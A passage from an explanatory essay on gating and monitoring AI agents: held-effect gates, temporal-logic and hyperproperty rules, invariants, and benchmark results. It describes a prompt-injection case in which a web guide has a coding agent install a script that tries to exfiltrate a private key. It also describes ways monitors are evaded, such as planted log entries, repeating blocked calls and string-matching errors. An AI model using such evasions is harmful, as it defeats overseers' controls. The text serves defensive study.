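Dependence is a problem for both measures. Krakovna and colleagues point out that inaction is a poor baseline for an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would cause a crash, so spilling coffee in the car looks harmless by comparison. Once payroll relies on the agent, doing nothing means nobody gets paid, so the stepwise baseline is already a disaster. The penalties also depend on what the agent can do, which the clerk's lost skill hardly affects. In the discussion under Vika's post, Turner accepts a similar limit, that a vase broken on the other side of the planet would never show up in the agent's calculations.

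Krakovna and colleagues' exact measure also takes too much computation to use outside toy environments. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's size during operation, with a statistical guarantee that bounds the long-run rate of bad outcomes. The total number of bad outcomes can still grow as the system takes more actions. At a rate of 1%, 10,000 actions can include 100 bad outcomes.

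### Holding effects back for joint review

Another option is to delay the effects of actions until someone can judge them together. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) built a gate that does this at the edge of the agent's virtual machine. A policy releases effects whose destination and other key values come from trusted sources, and refuses those that a rule forbids. The gate holds most of the rest while the agent continues as if they had happened. A language model or a person then reviews the held effects along with what the agent did next.

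In their example, a web guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves its work to the project's history. The script might be legitimate, so the gate holds it. When the agent saves its work, the script tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The gate blocks the transfer, and the reviewer can now see what the script was for and discards the script.

How long the gate can hold an effect depends on the effect's type. The gate can write file changes to a copy that only the agent sees. If the agent doesn't need a real answer to a request, the gate can hold the request and give the agent a placeholder. If the agent needs the answer for its next step, as when it fetches a web page, it can't continue until the request is sent, so the reviewer must decide before then. Hempel and colleagues' design does not hold replies to the user. Deadlines also limit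 how long the gate can hold an effect, since holding wages past payday causes harm even if the payment is later approved.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, the gate cut the success rate of attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks, about as many as without a defence. When the gate blocked actions instead of holding them or sending them for review, attacks succeeded about as rarely, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the tasks. Delay lowers the success rate on open-ended work, where later steps build on earlier ones. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

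These results provide little evidence about accumulation. Hempel and colleagues note that no existing benchmark builds an attack from steps that are each legitimate. Their policy checks where values come from but keeps no totals, so it would release all 41 of the company's payments if the suppliers were trusted. The prototype also keeps only one group of held effects open at a time. A new effect that needs holding forces a decision on the current group, so the prototype could not collect a week of doubtful payments for one review.

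A gate built for larger batches would also need a running total. At eight payments a day, a reviewer who approves each day's batch sees €4,000 every evening and cannot tell from any single batch that the fifth will exhaust the budget.

### Dependence across a society

The company could hire another clerk who knows how to export the hours, unless every company has made the same change. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control in this way, through many separate decisions and without any AI system seizing power.

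One argument begins with why institutions serve people. Voting, spending and law give people some direct control, but institutions have also needed human work and cooperation. A state that depends on taxes from its workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and a firm that needs staff has to offer them something. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions need people less, and people become less able to push back. Competition makes it hard for any one firm or country to keep relying on people. Losses in one area also spread to others, because people with less economic power have less political influence to protect what they still have.

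Labour's share of national income partly measures this dependence, but it would not capture a government's reliance on AI to draft laws, or people forming their opinions mainly in conversation with AI systems. No gate on an individual agent would detect the change, because each replacement of human work by AI may be exactly what the buyer wanted.

A critic can answer that people can remain in control without being economically necessary. Retired people keep their votes and property after they stop working. If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, they could also warn people that their influence was shrinking and help them organise against it. This is a good reply to the claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but a weaker one to the claim that it is a serious risk. Retired people live among workers whom the state still needs, and a warning does not remove the competitive pressure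 to continue. The critic's case therefore depends on people setting limits while institutions still need their cooperation.

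## Rules about whole sequences, written in temporal logic

A limit binds an agent only if it is written in a form that a gate can check. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, is a common choice for rules about which events may happen, in what order and how often.

### Safety and liveness

A *trace property* is a condition that a single trace either meets or violates. Alpern and Schneider showed in *Defining Liveness* (1985) that every trace property combines a safety property and a liveness property.

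A *safety property* rules out some bad event, such as deleting a backup without approval. Formally, *P* is a safety property if every trace that violates *P* has a finite prefix, or beginning, with no continuation that satisfies *P*, so nothing that happens later can repair the violation.

A *liveness property* requires something to happen eventually, as in "pay every approved invoice". An unpaid invoice doesn't show that this rule has been broken, because the payment may still come. Formally, *P* is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies *P*. The rule "pay every approved invoice, and never pay one twice" combines a liveness property and a safety property.

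### What a gate can enforce

Schneider proved that a monitor that watches one run and can only halt it enforces safety properties and nothing else. If the trace so far breaks the rule, the monitor must halt the program, because it cannot tell whether the program will do anything more. It must do this even when a later action would have corrected the violation. It can therefore enforce a rule exactly only if no later action can correct a violation of that rule.

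In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can forbid the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can do nothing. Likewise, an agent that never acts satisfies every safety rule the company could enforce this way. A safety guarantee therefore means little without a measure of how much work the agent still does.

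Safety rules are easy to combine. If several monitors watch the same run and each can halt it, together they enforce all of their rules. The company can therefore write separate rules for payments, backups and messages. However, combining guarantees about separate components requires contracts between those components.

A monitor that can suppress a program's actions and insert others can enforce more rules than one that can only halt the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied such monitors, called *edit automata*, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. Suppose the company requires every debit from one of its accounts to have a matching credit to another. A debit on its own breaks the rule, so a gate that can only halt the run would have to stop every transfer at the first step. An edit automaton, like Hempel and colleagues' gate, holds the debit back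 while the agent continues and releases both entries when the credit arrives.

This works for any rule that a run satisfies repeatedly, because the gate can release the held actions each time. Ligatti and colleagues call such rules *renewal properties*, meaning that an infinite run satisfies the rule exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. They include every safety property and some liveness properties, such as "a run that does anything must eventually perform an audit". "Close every file you open" is not a renewal property. If the agent always opens the next file before closing the last one, the files are never all closed at once, and the gate would hold the actions forever.

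Like Hempel and colleagues' method, this one also fails when the agent needs a real answer from outside, such as a reply to an email. A gate cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it does not have.

### Three company rules as formulas

Linear temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary logic. Each makes a statement about one step of a trace:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G φ | φ holds now and at every later step |
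| F φ | φ holds now or at some later step |
| X φ | φ holds at the next step |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step until then |
| ◆ φ | φ holds now or held at some earlier step |

With → for "if … then", ¬ for "not" and ∀ for "for every", three rules for the company's agent look like this:

- No deletion unless an approval for that copy came earlier: G ∀*c* (delete(*c*) → ◆ approve(*c*))
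- No message to outsiders after reading payroll data: G (read_payroll → G ¬send_outside)
- Every approved invoice gets paid: G ∀*i* (approve_invoice(*i*) → F pay(*i*))

The first two are safety properties. The third is a liveness property if the run can go on forever. If the run is finite, the payment has to come before it ends.

Without the variable *c*, the first rule would be G (delete → ◆ approve), and a manager who approved the deletion of one backup would have authorised the deletion of all four.

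### From a formula to an automaton

A gate can avoid rereading the whole trace before each action by turning the rule into an automaton, a set of states with arrows that show how each action changes the state. For one backup copy, the deletion rule needs two states, "not approved" and "approved". An approval moves the automaton from the first to the second. Only "approved" has an arrow for deletion, and every other action leaves the state unchanged.

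Suppose a manager approves deleting the 308-day-old copy, and the agent deletes it. The agent then proposes deleting the 217-day-old copy. That copy's automaton is still in the "not approved" state, which has no arrow for deletion, so the gate blocks the action. Schneider's monitor would end the run here, whereas a gate can refuse the action and let the agent try something else.

*Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties* points out that checking a rule about a fixed list of yes-or-no events takes a fixed amount of memory, however long the run. For a rule about every copy or every invoice, the gate has to store data about each one, so its memory use can grow.

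### Totals and time

Plain temporal logic handles running totals badly because "pay" is an event that either happens or doesn't, with no amount attached. If every payment were exactly €500, an automaton with 41 states could count from 0 to 40 payments and block the next. If payments can be any number of cents, it needs 2,000,001 states, one for every total from €0.00 to €20,000.00. A counter can keep the same total in one variable.

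*Metric first-order temporal logic* adds variables for data and time windows for the operators. It can express the earlier rule that ties the nightly refresh to a manual payroll run in the past 90 days:

G (refresh → ◆[0, 90 days] manual_payroll)

The gate cannot make anyone run payroll, but it controls the refresh, so it can enforce this rule.

*Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) added operators for sums and counts, like those in database languages. A formula can then limit payments over the past 30 days to a total of €20,000. Old payments drop out of the window, so an agent that spends the full amount each time the window clears can still spend at least €240,000 in a year. If the company has only €20,000, the window has to cover the whole period the budget has to last.

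### Checking an agent's tool calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a gate that applies such rules to language-model agents. A developer can require, for example, that the agent identify the customer before looking up an order, and that the customer own the order. Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into first-order logic. When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the trace and runs a solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together. The solver checks whether some continuation of the trace would satisfy every rule. If it finds one, the call runs. Otherwise the model has to propose something else.

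Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The figures below show results without and then with the gate:

| Model and setting | Runs that followed the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
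| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

The 100% figures are almost guaranteed by the design, because the gate enforces the policies that the researchers used for scoring. The increase in completed tasks is more informative. In 17 tasks at the shop, the simulated customer tried to get the agent to break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of these tasks without the gate and in none with it. With Qwen3-32B, the gate increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

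Agent-C has no operator for totals, but its rules can call functions that read the state of the agent's tools. The company could enforce its €20,000 limit by supplying a function that returns the amount paid so far. But Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the state, so a bookkeeper who pays a bill between the check and the agent's payment could still push the total over the limit.

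Their proof also guarantees less than "100%" suggests. The gate allows a call if some continuation of the trace would comply with the rules, even if the agent can't carry out that continuation. The agent can therefore reach a state with no safe way forward. The gate also can't force the agent to take an action that a rule requires later. If the agent stops before taking it, Agent-C can only record that the run ended in error.

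*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses one set of temporal formulas both to block calls and to score finished runs. The gate that blocks calls enforces only rules that an unfinished run can definitely violate, and leaves rules that require something to happen eventually until the run is over. The score is the weighted share of rules that the run satisfied.

Seven models were tested on procedures that required 2 to 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools. Without enforcement, they passed 74% to 100% of the checks on whether they correctly supplied the arguments stated in the prompt, but only 11% to 69% of the checks on the overall order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the order checks, so a correct result is poor evidence that an agent followed the procedure.

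Blocking a call with a warning raised the average score of five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rose from 0.60 to 0.87. The gate was weak because an agent could force a blocked call through by immediately repeating it unchanged. A stricter version ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule, and three models then scored lower than with no enforcement. Kimi-K2.6 fell from 0.83 to 0.72. The score counts steps that the agent has to take, and the agent cannot take them after its run is halted, which is a practical example of Schneider's limit.

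### Replaying recorded attacks

Kamath and colleagues wrote their rules for two particular businesses. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few general rules would work anywhere. They fed recorded runs into MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, instead of running agents.

All five rules have the form G ∀*a* (risky(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*)). The risky actions are destroying data, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and operating or reconfiguring a device. The first dataset consists of harmful chains built from ordinary-looking calls. The second contains attacks on an agent running GPT-4o and harmless runs by the same agent.

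| Recorded runs | Number | At least one rule fired |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chains | 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful attacks | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Benign runs | 123 | 29.3% |

With so few benign runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. Even 22% is too high for a gate that blocks actions. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the general rules only to flag runs for human review.

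The monitor worked correctly. Three other programs, one with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, flagged exactly the same 347 harmful chains. But only six of the 483 chains, and none of the runs in the second dataset, contained an approval. Without approvals, the rule "no risky action without approval" becomes "no risky action", and a list of suspicious tool names would give the same verdicts. On banking tasks, which require moving money, the rules fired on 97.4% of successful attacks but also on 79.2% of benign runs. The detection rates are therefore not evidence that temporal logic itself helps.

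Better record-keeping alone would not fix this, because in the second dataset the user speaks only once, at the start, and has no later chance to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 recorded customer-service conversations in which the agent was supposed to ask before changing anything. In 52.5% of them, the user gave explicit permission before the change. Approval rules could be useful in a setting like that, but those recordings contain no attacks to test them on.

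Rules that used more of the recorded data did better. One allowed a transfer only if the payee had already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account's records:

G ∀*p* (transfer(*p*) → ◆ known_payee(*p*))

The new rule cut false alarms on banking tasks from 44% under the general rule on money to 24%, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm figures come from only 25 benign runs, though the improvement also held across other models. In 700 benign banking runs, the new rule cleared 75 that the general one had flagged.

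Attackers could also exploit the new rule. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line in each flagged run that made the attacker's account look like an entry in the records. The monitor then accepted the payee in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this by having the monitor trust a payee only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. None of the planted lines worked after that, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still get past the monitor.

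The recordings had no timestamps either, so the researchers wrote their own logs to test rules about time. One rule allowed an export only if consent had been given less than 24 hours earlier. MonPoly allowed the export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. This confirms that the logic can express such rules, but the test did not measure how many real attacks they would catch. To make real tests possible, Kekatos and colleagues propose that logs record twelve fields for each event, including the time, the approval it relied on, and the state before and after.

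### Alarms at the last step

In the second dataset, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, usually just one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call, and in 29.9% no rule fired. Each chain in the first dataset ends with the harmful action. A rule fired before that last step in 11.8% of cases and only at that step in 61.5%, while no rule fired in 26.7%.

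A gate checks each call before it runs, so it can prevent a violation even at the last step. Blocking the 41st payment keeps spending within the company's budget. But blocking the last step helps much less if earlier steps have already done damage. Suppose the agent deletes the newest backups first under the earlier rule that another copy must remain. The gate blocks the fourth deletion, but the surviving copy is 308 days old. A rule that protected the newest copy would have blocked the first deletion.

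If the rule against dependence on the agent only required that payroll run without it, a violation would show up only on the day someone switched the agent off. The 90-day rule gives an earlier warning because it requires regular practice while the agent is still in use.

Stopping late can also cause harm. Elkoussy and Perez warn that halting a transaction partway can leave a system in an inconsistent state, for example, when money has left one account but not reached the other. Whether a gate should block, warn, undo earlier steps or call a person depends on the task, and their two enforcement modes do not determine which response is right.

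### Who writes the rules

Elkoussy and Perez expect experts in each field to write the rules and did not study what happens when the experts get them wrong. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate the shop's written policy into Agent-C's language. An agent running Qwen3-8B scored the same with the generated rules as with the hand-written ones. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only ordinary customers, who would not look for gaps in the rules. It also began with a clear written policy, which the company in the running example never had for its payroll.

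Combining rules can change what they mean. Suppose a company wants its agent to read a contract and then get approval before signing it. A developer might write one rule requiring approval before signing and another requiring reading before approval. Together, these rules also forbid the agent from seeking approval for a contract it hasn't read, even if it never signs it. Kamath and colleagues point out this problem in their own rule language.

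A monitor can also fail by matching real events to the wrong terms in a formula. Kekatos and colleagues identified approvals by searching tool names for certain strings. One string, "ack", was meant to match acknowledgements but also matched "slack". Whenever an agent added someone to a Slack workspace or removed them, the monitor recorded an approval and ignored every risky action for the rest of the run. With this error and a similar one, the rules detected only 61.6% of successful attacks.

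Nothing in the formula would have revealed that mistake. Schneider recommends testing a formal rule by deriving its consequences or running it on example scenarios, and looking for unintended results. The company could run last year's log through its new rules and ask the staff about every action the gate would have blocked, and about any regrettable ones they remember that it would have allowed.

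## Rules that compare several runs: hyperproperties

The company can check a temporal formula against its log one run at a time. That method fails for rules about how an agent's possible runs differ, which include most rules about keeping secrets.

In an example from *Local Allow, Global Deny*, by Pandey, Jain and colleagues, a user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting. The assistant may tell colleagues when she is free, but not why she is busy at other times. Slots 10 and 11 are both free. The assistant offers slot 10 if one of her busy slots is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 if that same busy slot is a confidential interview. Either message names a free slot and mentions no interview, but a colleague who knows how the assistant chooses can work out from the offer why she is busy.

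### Properties of sets of runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a system as the set of all traces it can produce. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if every trace the system can produce is in that set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces, so it specifies which whole systems are acceptable. One example is the rule that the mean response time over all runs must stay below one second. One slow run doesn't show whether a system breaks this rule, because the mean also depends on the other runs.

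*Noninterference*, the best-known hyperproperty, requires that secrets never change what outsiders see. In its simplest form, any two runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs, whatever their secret inputs.

A single finite trace is enough to prove that a system violates an ordinary safety property. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *k-safety* if at most *k* finite traces are always enough to prove a violation. The simple form of noninterference is 2-safety. As an example with a larger *k*, they describe a system that splits a secret into *k* shares and can output shares in different runs. It may take *k* runs to violate the rule that the system must never release all the shares.

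Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, which adds "for every trace" (∀) and "for some trace" (∃) to linear temporal logic. If *l* is the public input and *o* the public output, the simple form of noninterference is

∀π ∀π′ ((*l*_π ↔ *l*_π′) → G (*o*_π ↔ *o*_π′))

In words, if two runs π and π′ start with the same public input, their public outputs agree at every step. According to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023), a program can efficiently check such a formula against a finite model of a system, but each switch between ∀ and ∃ exponentially increases the computation required. The bigger obstacle for a language-model agent is that nobody has a finite model that accurately describes its behaviour.

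### Why a monitor of single runs cannot catch the leak

Pandey and colleagues write the scheduling rule as a condition on every pair of runs *t* and *t′* that the assistant could produce:

if low(*t*) = low(*t′*) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t′*)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t′*))

Here low is the public input, such as the request for a meeting, and hi is the calendar, including the reasons. *D* keeps only what the assistant may reveal, namely which slots are free. Obs is the message the assistant sends, and α keeps the parts of the message that matter to the policy, such as the offered slots and the recipient. Someone has to choose *D* and α for each task, which can take a lot of judgment.

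They prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violations of this rule. For any run *t*, there could be an assistant that can only produce *t*. This assistant obeys the rule, because *t* can only be compared with itself and the two disclosures are equal. An alarm on *t* would therefore be a false alarm. Since this holds for every run, the monitor can never raise an alarm.

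More history can fix a gate that fails to track the company's payments. It doesn't help here, because the theorem applies even to a monitor that records the complete run and can use any model as a judge.

The theorem does depend on the word "never". A monitor that accepts some false alarms can catch some leaks, and Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how many. Let *P*₀ be the distribution of traces from a system that keeps its secrets and *P*₁ the distribution from one that leaks. Xu measures a monitor by its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks it blocks and the share of clean traces it approves. For a monitor of single traces, this is at most

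½ + ½ TV(*P*₀, *P*₁)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

If a customer-service assistant gives a user someone else's delivery address, the reply looks normal, so TV is close to 0 and no monitor of single traces can do much better than chance. If the assistant gives the blood type "O+" as the address, TV is 1, and a 20-line program catches every case. Xu's nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged only 60.9% on leaks of this obvious kind. Telling them to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised their average by about 25 percentage points. Newer models may need less prompting, but the same upper limit applies to them. TV is also close to 0 for the scheduling leak, because both offers name a free slot.

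### What happened when models judged the leak

Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each judged ten versions of the scheduling leak three times. When shown one action at a time, eight of the models blocked nothing in any of their 30 trials. Kimi-K2.6 blocked at least one action in three trials, but it also did so in one of 30 control trials with no leak, so its blocks probably reflected general caution. All nine models blocked an obvious attempt to forward data to an outsider every time, so leniency alone does not explain why they missed the scheduling leak.

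When the same models saw both runs together, eight of them flagged the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. This is good evidence that the missing information was the main problem. But the paper does not report how often the models flagged harmless pairs, and a model that flagged any difference between runs would also score 30 out of 30.

They also surveyed six published designs for controlling agents and found none that compares two runs. They relied on the designs' descriptions and did not run the software.

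To test whether agents actually leak in this way, the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 80 scheduling tasks, keeping the free slots fixed and varying only the hidden reason. They found no leak, so the rate is below 3.7% with 95% confidence. Their first analysis had found a statistically significant leak, but when they read the raw outputs, they saw that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions. Their software had counted an incidental difference in wording as a leak.

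Xu had a similar problem. Two language models approved an early version of the benchmark, but the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Fixing this invalidated three findings.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* also reports that a live agent exceeded its disclosure limit in 22 of 60 runs. Each violation can be detected from the record of a single run, so the limit was an ordinary safety property rather than a hyperproperty, and a guard that keeps a running total can enforce it.

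### A cap across all users

Some rules need only a better log, though they seem to require comparing runs. Suppose the company's agent handles each customer's complaint in a separate run and can refund up to €500 per run, while the company can afford €20,000 in refunds altogether. Exceeding that total takes at least 41 runs, so the cap looks like a hyperproperty, much like the rule about secret shares.

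But the company can record all the runs in one log, in the order they happen. The cap is then a condition on a single long trace, and the gate can enforce it with the same running total it uses for payments. The gate could count released shares of a secret the same way.

A joint log is not enough to determine whether the assistant obeys noninterference. The log might show that the assistant offered slot 11 in a week with an interview. But the rule also depends on what the assistant would have offered that week if the busy slot had been an ordinary meeting, which the log can't show because that run never happened.

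A long log might contain two weeks with the same free slots and different reasons, but exact matches will be rare unless the user's weeks are very regular. If a working week has 40 one-hour slots, each either free or busy, there are about a trillion possible patterns. Even when two weeks match, something else may have changed, such as the wording of the request.

A designer can therefore ask whether a complete record of what happened would show that the rule had been broken. If it would, the gate needs memory. Otherwise, someone has to find out what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

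### Connecting two systems that keep their secrets

Combining systems that each satisfy noninterference can also produce a system that violates it. In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) analyses a counterexample by McCullough. Two components process secret requests, and an outsider can send a command that cancels any request in progress. A component with no request in progress replies "nothing to cancel" half the time and otherwise stays silent. If each component finishes requests faster than they can arrive, it never has one in progress when the command comes, so its reply reveals nothing about them.

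Now suppose someone connects the two components in a loop, so that each passes its finished requests to the other. A secret request then circulates indefinitely, and one of them is always working on it. Both components reply "nothing to cancel" 25% of the time if there is no secret request, but never if there is one. An outsider who gets that reply from both therefore knows that no secret request came in. McLean puts the leak at about 0.17 bits each time.

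McLean attributes the problem to feedback. Several versions of noninterference still hold when information flows only from one component to the next, but most can fail when it flows in a loop. These versions require certain combinations of secret and public behaviour to remain possible, and a loop rules out some of those combinations because each component has to accept what the other sends back. A stricter property called separability holds even in loops, but it works only in systems where public activity never affects secret activity.

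Agents that exchange messages form loops of this kind. A company could test its scheduling agent and its email agent separately, find no leak in either, and still have a leak when the two run together.

Removing possible runs from a system can also cause a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably, so either output is possible whatever the secret is. If a gate blocked the two fixed choices, the system would always output the secret. Removing runs can break only rules that require other runs to remain possible. It cannot break a trace property, because each remaining run is as acceptable as before. It also cannot break a *k*-safety rule such as the scheduling one, because any *k* runs that break the rule afterwards were already possible.

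### Running the agent twice

The gate can find out what the agent would have done by running it again. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a system satisfies a *k*-safety rule exactly when *k* copies of it, running side by side, satisfy an ordinary safety property. Before sending an offer, the gate could run the assistant on a copy of the calendar in which the interview is an ordinary meeting, and hold the offer if the slots differ from those in the original offer.

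This roughly doubles the computation required, and the gate must keep the extra run from sending real messages or changing real data. The method tests only the substitute reasons someone thought to try.

The gate has to execute the extra run. When Xu told language models to imagine the extra run and compare the results, their balanced accuracy was 50.4%, no better than chance, and they predicted the real result only 1.2% of the time. With an executed second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two, their balanced accuracy was 90.0%.

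The rule must also specify what to compare, because a language model may word the same answer differently each time. When Xu's monitors compared only the requested field, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic.

Xu proves that this trade-off gets worse as replies get richer. Suppose a reply has 100 features, each of which changes independently in 10% of harmless reruns, and a leak is equally likely to affect any one of them. If the monitor blocks whenever a compared feature differs, it does best when it compares nine or ten features, with a balanced accuracy of about 52%. A designer can do much better by comparing something that rarely varies for harmless reasons, such as the offered slot instead of the wording around it, but the monitor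 will then miss leaks in the wording.

Some hyperproperties cannot be checked by comparing just two runs. One requires every run to look, to outsiders, like some run that started in a public state. A monitor that only observes runs can never prove a violation, because a matching run might still appear later. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025), the monitor constructs the runs it needs, using a function supplied in advance. To avoid false alarms, the function has to cover every run that could start in a public state. This is feasible for a well-understood program, but a language model can write almost anything, so a function that covered all its possible runs would produce a match for nearly every observed run.

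Difficulties like these may explain why *PACE* (2026), which studies controls on agents' tool calls, uses noninterference as a standard for comparison but doesn't claim to achieve it. Comparing two runs formally requires an adequate model of each, and a tool's code may not show which inputs the agent will choose.

### Tracking data or withholding it

*Taint tracking* needs only one run. The gate labels sensitive data, carries the label over whenever the agent copies or processes the data, and blocks any message that contains labelled data. It would stop the assistant from writing "I have an interview", but it would miss the scheduling leak because the message contains only a free slot, which the assistant may reveal. The interview influenced only which free slot the assistant chose.

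The gate could label everything the agent does after reading the reasons, since any of it might depend on them. That would catch the leak, but Pandey and colleagues note that it blocks nearly every later disclosure, including harmless ones. For example, an assistant that had opened the full calendar could no longer offer any slot.

For scheduling, a better solution is to give the part of the system that writes the offer only the list of free slots. The offer then cannot depend on the reasons, so nobody has to check whether it does. This may require an extra run, and it makes the assistant less useful, since it could no longer suggest, for example, moving a routine meeting to make room. Someone must also know in advance which information the task needs, which is much easier for a calendar than for a general office agent.

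### Random agents

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same calendar can lead to slot 10 on one run and slot 11 on the next. An assistant that chose between free slots by coin toss would break the strict two-run rule without leaking anything. For a random agent, the rule should instead require each offer to have the same probability whatever the hidden reason is.

An auditor can test this only by sampling. The result is always statistical, because any finite set of runs is consistent both with an agent that leaks slightly and with one that doesn't. Xu shows that reliably detecting a difference of ε between the distributions takes on the order of 1/ε² runs for each condition, which is about 100 runs for a difference of 10 percentage points and about 10,000 for a difference of one percentage point.

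Outsiders can also collect samples. Suppose the assistant offers the later of two free slots 60% of the time if the user has a regular hospital appointment, and 50% of the time otherwise. One later offer multiplies the odds that she has the appointment by only 1.2. If a colleague receives 100 offers and 60 are for the later slot, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.5. A guard might reasonably approve any one of those offers, so a limit on the leak has to cover all of them together. The designer can set such a limit if they can express the privacy loss from each message as a number.

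## Invariants: conditions every approved action must preserve

A limit on a total, such as money or privacy loss, has to hold after every action in a run of unknown length. A gate that checks one action at a time can guarantee this, and the proof is by mathematical induction.

A condition *I* on the state is an *inductive invariant* if it meets two requirements:

1. *I* holds in the starting state.
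2. If *I* holds and the gate permits an action, *I* also holds in every state that the action can lead to.

The first requirement means that *I* holds before any actions. The second means that if *I* holds after *n* actions, it also holds after *n* + 1. By induction, *I* holds after any number of actions.

The limit on the company's running total, *S* ≤ 20,000, is such a condition. The total starts at zero, and the gate permits only payments that keep it within the limit. These two facts prove that the limit always holds, whatever the agent plans and however many payments it makes, and the gate needs only one short certificate per action. This makes an invariant the most direct answer to the problem of approved actions adding up.

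However, induction proves only that the condition the designer wrote down is preserved. Applied to the original €500 rule, it proves that every payment so far was at most €500, which does not protect the budget. If the state doesn't contain the total, the designer cannot write a condition that limits it. Likewise, the designer cannot require that the clerk remain able to run payroll if the state doesn't record whether the clerk can.

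### A true condition that induction cannot prove

Payments often settle some time after the agent sends them. Let *paid* be the money that has left the account and *pending* the payments still on their way. Suppose *paid* is €19,000 and the gate checks only that *paid* + *p* ≤ 20,000 for each new payment *p*. The agent sends three payments of €500, and each passes because the others are still *pending* and don't count towards *paid*. When all three settle, *paid* is €20,500.

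The condition "*paid* is at most €20,000" is not inductive here, because a settlement can break it without any new request to the gate. The usual remedy is *strengthening*, which means finding a stricter condition that is inductive and implies the original one. In this case it is

*paid* + *pending* ≤ 20,000

Sending a payment raises *pending*, and the gate checks the new sum before the payment goes out. Settlement moves money from *pending* to *paid* without changing the sum, and a cancellation lowers the sum. The gate would now allow two of the three payments and block the third.

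Once the gate uses the stricter test, *paid* never exceeds €20,000, but induction cannot prove this from the weaker condition alone. A state with €19,900 paid and €500 pending satisfies the weaker condition, and the next settlement would break it. The company never reaches that state, but only the stricter condition rules it out. A failed induction may therefore mean that the condition is true but needs strengthening.

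Some totals grow even when nobody acts. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agent running jobs on rented computers, where the bill rises until the jobs are stopped. If *b* is the bill, *r* its maximum growth rate, *h* the time needed to shut everything down and *B* the budget, their invariant is *b* + *rh* ≤ *B*. With a budget of €1,000, a rate of €2 a minute and a ten-minute shutdown, the bill must stay at or below €980 while jobs are running. A control program that checks the bill every five minutes must start the shutdown if it finds the bill above €970, because the bill could rise by another €10 before the next check.

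### From a contract to a proof obligation

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi call their full design Proof-Carrying Contracts. The parties first agree on a contract, which defines the state, the part of the state the agent may see, the tools it may use, and the clauses that must always hold. Together, these clauses form the invariant *C*. The contract also includes a control program that keeps *C* true between the agent's calls, and a test for whether the contract is active.

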